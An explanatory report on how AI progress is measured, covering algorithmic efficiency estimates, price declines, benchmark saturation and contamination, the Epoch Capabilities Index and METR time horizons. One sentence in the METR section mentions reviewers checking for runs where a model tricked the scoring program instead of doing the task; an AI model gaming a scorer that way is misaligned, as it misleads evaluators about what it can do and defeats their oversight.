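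The simplest way to estimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of performance and find the least compute anyone needed to reach it each year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. But the method can give absurd results when there are only a few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

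Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took a more statistical approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from Hoffmann's formula, assumed that better methods multiply a model's effective size and effective data by a constant factor every year, and fitted the result to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. Their figures imply a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period.

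The fit assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who also studies AI progress, objected that this is false and biases the result. Developers with better methods may also use more compute, and the formula cannot separate the two advantages. Anson Ho, the first author, accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower and has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

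Newer studies mostly measure performance by benchmark results, which lets them include some of the gains from training after pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one score. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and attributes the remaining progress to better methods. The central estimate of that progress depends heavily on the family used, at four, five or twenty times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, returns to the simple method of drawing a line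 through the most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025.

| Source | Performance measure | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks | 3.5× | 1.9–37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from several studies | 10× | 2–50 |
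| MIRI | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | about 16–60× | |

The highest estimates are for catching up to a level that another model has already reached. This is easier than advancing the frontier because developers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which makes the small model look very efficient. But distillation alone does not show developers how to build a model better than the best teacher.

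These ranges are too wide to reveal a moderate change of slope. If yearly efficiency gains had risen from threefold to sixfold, both rates would fit within most of the intervals. A single large improvement is easier to see. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. At a normal gain of threefold a year, this equals about two years of progress, but reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question.

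### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates also assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small, modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave the modern design a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced after 2017, but the actual advantage was only 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements that the team couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

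The team found much of the missing gain by training larger models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extended to a typical notable model of 2023, the curves give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the switch to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Hoffmann's.

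Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the models to which the team applied the result. With an extrapolation this long, a small error in the slope would change the total a great deal.

Evidence from small models agrees with the slow end of the estimate. In a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on fixed text, as quickly as possible. Gundlach calculates that the records amount to an efficiency gain of 1.6 times a year since 2019, almost exactly what the team's experiments imply at that scale. Including gains from better data and better use of it raises the figure to about 2.2. Some of the winning techniques probably don't work on larger models, so even these rates may overstate progress at the frontier.

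If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who keep training the same kind of modern transformer with more and more compute but invent nothing new. Their efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with scale, but it would not rise at all relative to a slightly simpler transformer. Exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency is therefore weak evidence of a steady stream of discoveries, and slower growth in compute could slow it too. This matters for any forecast in which AI systems speed up progress through research alone. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the biggest past advances.

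Scale alone can't explain why models have improved. Epoch AI notes that they improved a lot in the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. The evidence on data is mixed. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense using fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, compared with roughly 100 billion for the original. Gundlach attributes part of this reduction to avoiding repeated passes and choosing a better dataset size, and suspects that higher-quality text accounted for a factor of two to four.

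### Falling prices

Prices are easier to observe than training methods. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a September report from Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question. The 75% is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Pplware's Portuguese account of the report.

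Rates vary widely around this average. Costs fell 7–10-fold a year for games and 16–19-fold for mathematics, and Epoch AI had earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Costs also fall fastest when a level has just been reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, which slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition removes it. The 725-fold fall in the GPQA example may therefore partly reflect an unusually high starting price. It also applies only to customers who always switch to the cheapest suitable model, and few do.

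The price of running a model can fall 13-fold without algorithms becoming 13 times as efficient, because it also falls when chips improve or profit margins shrink. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also concern training a model rather than running it. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by using more training compute, through overtraining or distillation, which lowers the price but makes training less efficient. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes roughly ten to a hundred times as much training compute.

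*The Price of Progress* (2025) removes some of these effects by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, so competition keeps prices near costs. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it finds that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. This is close to the 2.7 that Ho's team found for training, but both ranges are wide enough that the match could be a coincidence. Chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, which can explain only a small part of the gap between 3.2 and 13. That leaves a factor of about 2.7 to be explained by competition, extra training and differences between the benchmarks and periods that the two studies cover.

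## Benchmark scores and how quickly they reach their ceiling

To measure what a model can do, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is the percentage of tasks the model gets right, so it can't exceed 100%. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. MMLU, the standard test of the early 2020s, took roughly four years to saturate, while the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, took 14 months.

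### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86% (GPT-4, March 2023) | Above 90% by early 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (late 2023, full GPQA) | 85% (October 2025) | 96.0% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% (2023) | 71.7% (2024) | Harder coding tests have taken its place |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% (early 2025) | about 25% (October 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |
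| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2% (November 2024) | about 25% (October 2025) | 87% (June 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 31% (January 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%, and some models still did little better in 2022. *UL2* (2022), a paper on a Google language model, reports 27.5% for one of the company's older models. Less than a year later, GPT-4 scored 86%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites scores above 90% for the leading models by 2025. MMLU has since dropped out of use for frontier models. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with five other models on about 40 tests, and MMLU was not among them.

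GPQA asks PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Diamond is its most carefully vetted subset. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, experts with PhD-level training scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Models overtook them in about a year, though the exact date depends on which scores count. OpenAI announced 87.7% for its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, but *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) puts the leading models at about 75% that month. The gap may be partly because OpenAI had not yet released o3, so outsiders could not test it.

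SWE-bench gives a model a description of a fault in real open-source software and checks the model's repair with the software's own tests. Stanford University's AI Index recorded a gain of 67.3 percentage points in SWE-bench scores in one year. Scores on newer coding tests are also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

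Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in more than 100 fields, still separates the best models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.2% for that model and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models used tools, while the 2025 scores are probably for models without them, so some of the rise may come from tool use.

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath so that models would not reach its ceiling quickly, using unpublished problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported in 2024 that the best of six leading models solved 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers distilled each one from weeks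 of research. Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

AI models had together solved every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem by September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version, and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

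### Why scores follow an S-curve

A model's score depends on how its ability compares with the difficulty of the questions. While nearly all the questions are too hard, the model can improve a great deal and still fail them. Once its ability reaches the level at which most of the questions lie, each further improvement brings many of them within reach. Near the top only a few hard questions remain, and the score flattens again. A simple formula for this curve is

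score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the model's ability and d is the typical difficulty of the questions, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals d gets half of them right. In the table, ability starts four units below d and rises by exactly two units every year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Gain in points | | 10 | 38 | 38 | 10 |

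Someone looking only at the benchmark scores would conclude in year 2 that progress had almost quadrupled in speed and in year 4 that it had collapsed, but neither change occurred in the underlying ability.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 followed this shape closely. The best score rose by about four points a month between July 2025 and January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. It then rose by about 12 points a month until June, and about three a month from then until September.

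The steepness of the middle of the curve depends on the test as well as the models. If all the questions are about equally difficult, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the same gain raises the score only slightly. On a multiple-choice test, the curve also starts at the score expected from guessing (25% on MMLU), so models scoring 25% and 27% may be hard to tell apart even if one knows considerably more.

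Scores on real benchmarks don't always rise so smoothly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) studied how scores change over time, using a large public collection of test results. Scores on some benchmarks, such as the image-recognition test ImageNet, rose continuously. Others stalled, and a few of those later rose in a burst, so a plateau doesn't prove that a test has reached its ceiling.

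*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by how close the top models' scores are. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, then calculates a saturation index, e^(−R²). The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 when the gap is much larger than its uncertainty. The paper counts 0.7 or more as high saturation.

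GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the five best models in OpenAI's September comparison scored between 93.7% and 96.0%, a gap of four or five questions. This gives an index of 0.93 when uncertainty is calculated with the square root of the number of questions, which Akhtar's team uses so that very large tests don't dominate the results. Using the full 198 questions in the formula instead lowers the index to 0.34.

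By the team's measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated, since they can detect smaller differences between models. The figure of 29 probably overstates how many tests the models have mastered, because the index doesn't depend on how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models all scored 20% would also count as saturated, although the researchers prefer to call that stagnation.

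### How the choice of tests steepens the chart

A test is of little use for showing improvement if every model passes it or every model scores zero. Researchers therefore build new tests just beyond the reach of current models, and developers stop reporting the old ones. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on a coding test called FrontierCode 1.1. Two months later Anthropic's comparison used FrontierCode 2.0. The change of test lowered GPT-6 Astra's score to 42.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 50.9% to 32.4%.

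FrontierMath also has a successor. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. The researchers chose only unsolved problems, so the starting score was zero, and GPT-6 Astra then solved two.

A well-known chart plots the score histories of many benchmarks together. It usually sets the first AI score on each test at −100 and human performance at 0, so every line rises the same distance to reach the human level, and its slope depends only on how long that took. The lines for handwriting and speech recognition rise over more than a decade. The line for reading comprehension starts rising sharply after 2016 and passes the human level by 2018. Later lines are even steeper.

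But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the lines can't be joined into one trend, because each measures something different. In 2013, no one could have predicted from the speech-recognition line when reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly. Reaching the human level also matters less than it seems to, since the language models that beat people at the reading test in 2018 were still useless for most tasks.

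The lines on a chart of benchmark scores can get steeper for newer tests even if progress is steady. Suppose researchers publish three tests every year, and models always take two years to pass the first, five to pass the second and ten to pass the third. A chart drawn in 2026 that shows only the tests models have passed will include all three from 2016, which took an average of 5.7 years. It will include only the first two from 2021, which took an average of 3.5 years, and only the first from 2024, which took two years. The other tests from 2021 and 2024 are missing because models haven't passed them yet.

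Tests that start later can also look steeper because they join a trend already under way. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath and 19% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% and 88% on the corrected versions, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By then Tier 4, which was meant to be harder, was no harder for the best model. Its line is steeper because it started eight months after the other tiers and reached the same level at the same time.

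A real acceleration is still possible, but a chart of this type would look much the same with or without one. Evidence for or against it has to come from measures that stay comparable from the weakest models to the strongest.

### Errors in the answer keys

Models sometimes lose points for correct answers because the test contains errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a sample of MMLU by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where possible. Margondai and colleagues report the resulting estimate that 6.5% of questions contain errors. A model that always gave the true answer would therefore score about 93.5%, plus any points from flawed questions with usable keys. A rise from 90% to 93% could be a large part of the progress MMLU could still measure, and a score well above that could mean that a model had learned the mistakes.

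FrontierMath's errors were far more common, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. OpenAI noticed more mistakes than it expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians reviewed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count of 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350.

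In Tier 4 alone, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026, answering 15 of 48 problems correctly. If all 15 were among the 31 problems that needed no repair, the model had already solved about half of those. Part of the S-curve's steep rise, from 31% to 88% over the next five months, would then be due to changes in the test.

### Leaked questions, targeted training and test conditions

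Much of the text that models train on comes from the web, where many benchmark questions also appear. A model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without being able to work it out, a problem researchers call contamination. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of SWE-bench in which models had to name the faulty file from only a description of the problem. The models succeeded far more often on software projects in the benchmark than on others, which suggests that they had memorised parts of those projects. Leaked solutions and weak tests may have inflated success rates on SWE-bench several times over.

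One way to estimate how much a score depends on test material having appeared in the training data is to repeat the test with new material. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI worried that the models' training data may have included the older vulnerabilities, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

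| Model | ExploitBench | Version with recent vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Contamination may not explain all of Astra's 61-point drop, because the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. But the original score of 100% is clearly a poor predictor of how the model would do on new software. Astra's lead over the other model grew from 21.5 points to 33.5 on the recent vulnerabilities.

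Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, too few to settle whether keeping questions private slows saturation. FrontierMath allows a more direct check because OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. It did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, so leaked answers don't explain its score, though the numbers are small and come from one 2025 model.

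Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions, by practising on tasks of the same kind. This often produces a real skill, but a narrower one than the score suggests. Bengio and colleagues warn that such gains do not always carry over to practical work. The gains are also hard to measure, because nobody outside a company can compare its model with a version without the extra training. Akhtar's team suspects that pressure to train for tests is one reason older tests are more saturated, although it cannot establish the cause from its data.

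Even with a clean test, the way it is run can change a score by more than a year of progress might. An AI agent needs software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and manages its work. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On GPQA Diamond, which needs no scaffold, the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the settings.

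The most prominent disagreement of this sort concerned o3. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in its own test the following April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model on a different selection of problems, and may have given it a better scaffold or more computing time. OpenAI's figure implies a sudden leap from 2% within weeks, but the rise is much gentler if Epoch AI's figure is used.

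### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work than any of these tests. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. There is no answer key to memorise. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a model that succeeded on 41.3%.

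Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, are far below those on academic tests. GPT-6 Astra answered 96% of GPQA Diamond's questions and 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4's, but completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects. A project can fail because of one missing file or one ugly drawing, regardless of the agent's knowledge. Yet scores have risen about as fast as on the academic tests. Humanity's Last Exam went from 5% to 25% in less than a year, and the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. It is therefore hard to attribute all the benchmark gains to leaked questions and training for exams.

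More than half of the gain came at the end. The S-curve explains part of that, since it steepens as a score passes 20%. On the simple curve above, steady progress multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor every month. Between the first agents and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the odds grew tenfold in 11 months, or by a factor of about 1.2 a month. From Astra to Fable 5.2, they grew 2.7-fold in two months, or by a factor of about 1.6 a month. So the curve does not explain all of the late surge, but the second rate comes from comparing two models from different companies.

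Realistic tests based on paid work also give conflicting results. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the expert in just under half of these comparisons. That same year, the best agent managed 2.5% of the freelance projects. In the autumn of 2025, someone could therefore have cited a respectable benchmark to claim that AI can do half of professional work, or almost none of it.

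## Measuring every model on one scale

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the test was, and the tests behind the conflicting results of late 2025 differed widely in difficulty. Two measures are meant to place models from many generations on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluation group METR, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans.

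### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI compares its method to chess ratings. Chess puzzles can have ratings on the same scale as players, and a player's chance of solving a puzzle depends on the gap between the two. The index likewise gives every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D. The formula is the S-curve from the previous section with one addition, a steepness α for each benchmark, which is higher the more alike its questions are in difficulty:

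score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A program estimates these three quantities from the scores. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, compares the predicted scores with the real ones, and adjusts the numbers until the squared errors are as small as it can make them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They did not give the program release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

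A small example shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Suppose that three models, P, Q and R, have these scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | |
| Q | 88% | 12% |
| R | | 50% |

If both tests have a steepness of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0, then P, which gets half the easy test right, has an ability of 0. Q scores 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2, because 1/(1 + e^−2) is 0.88. Q scores only 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be two units above Q's ability, at 4. R gets half the hard test right, so its ability is also 4. The formula predicts that R would score 98% on the easy test and P would score 2% on the hard one.

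The comparison between P and R rests entirely on Q. It also depends on the steepness: if the easy test were half as steep, Q's 88% would put it four units above P instead of two. In real data many models link each pair of tests, and the links never agree exactly, so the program looks for the best compromise. Some of Epoch AI's published data look like this:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
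|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 98.4 | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | | 7% | 1% |
| o3, high setting (April 2025) | 144.3 | | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, medium setting (August 2025) | 150.0 | | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 has scores on both of the first two tests, and the three later models have scores on both the competition problems and FrontierMath. These overlaps make it possible to place the small Llama model and GPT-5 on the same scale, even though they have no test in common here.

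### Why the units are a choice

The scores determine only the gaps between abilities and difficulties, so someone has to choose where the scale starts and how large a unit is. In the example, the predicted scores would not change if we added 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if we multiplied every ability and difficulty by ten and divided every steepness by ten. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 at its medium setting. One unit in the paper equals about 23 points on the index.

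Index scores therefore work like temperatures in Celsius. Differences between scores can be compared, but GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it a fifth more capable than GPT-4, which scored 126.

The choice of curve has deeper consequences. Under the logistic formula, every extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, and this is the only sense in which two units are equal. One could just as well rate each model by x = e^C and each benchmark by y = e^D, and write the formula as

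score = x^α / (x^α + y^α)

Rewriting the capability score C as x = e^C doesn't change any predicted benchmark score. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, which is linear growth in C but exponential growth in x, at about 73% a year. Benchmark results can't show which description is right, but they can show which of two models is more capable and, if everyone uses the same scale, whether the pace on that scale has changed.

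### Where the index is weakest

Estimates for models from 2022 and earlier are much less certain than those for later models. Few of the older models have results on enough of the benchmarks used for later ones, so Epoch AI left them out when it launched the index. Weak models also score close to zero on newer tests, where the curve is almost flat. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the smallest Llama 3 all got about 1% on the competition problems, although their index scores are 126, 117 and 116. Only easier tests can separate weak models, and the oldest models have few results on those tests.

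The estimates are noisy even for well-known models of 2023. GPT-4's March version scores 125.7 on the index, and its June version scores 122.2. OpenAI may have made the model slightly worse, or the difference may come from which tests were run on each version. At the pace Ho and colleagues found, the 3.5-point gap equals about three months of progress.

A flat curve causes the opposite problem for new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores are evidence that a test is hard but provide little evidence of how hard. Ho and colleagues think the program somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests.

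The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which its designers admit is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than its estimated ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, the Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The formula still accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The index is therefore a fair summary of how models rank overall, but it is a poor guide to choosing one for a particular job.

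### How METR measures a time horizon

An index score of 150 doesn't show what work a model could do. The time horizon has a more concrete unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Second Thoughts explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The first consists of 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each of which takes a person between one and 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, contains machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, adds tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. All the tasks have clear success criteria that a computer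 can check.

METR then pays people to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that testers failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

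Next, each model attempts every task six times, using a scaffold. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

The last step is another logistic curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, METR fits the probability of success against the logarithm of the time people needed. One way to write the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

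where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the rate at which success declines on longer tasks. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figures imply a horizon of 4.9 hours and a β of about 0.77. The curve then predicts that the model will succeed on 93% of ten-minute tasks, 77% of one-hour tasks and 37% of tasks that take people nearly ten hours.

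The result measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, so it isn't 50% on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

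### From two seconds to 16 hours

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
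| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours or more | |

The GPT-2 figure comes from emptysqua.re's review, and the GPT-3.5 figure comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figures for GPT-4 to GPT-5 come from version 1.1 of METR's estimates, which uses more tasks than the original. The figures for the next three models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

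In its original study, METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The fitted doubling time was 196 days, with an interval from 162 to 223. The endpoints alone give a similar rate of one doubling every 6.8 months. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to the 50 minutes that METR first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a factor of 1,500, or about ten and a half doublings, in six years.

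The horizon also agrees fairly well with the ECI, though the index did not use METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the others:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This conversion gives a horizon of just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's own figures. On the remaining models, ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Most single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well, with a median of 62% among those with enough data. The two scales are built from different tests but rank models in much the same way, and forecasters have used such conversions to guess the horizons of models that METR has not measured.

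### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To measure a horizon well, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The original version had only 14 tasks that long. Adding more helped lower the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

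Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. Its interval runs from about five hours to more than 60. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes. Cotra, who also works at METR, described the tasks as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Models with true horizons of 20 and 100 hours might get similar results on this test.

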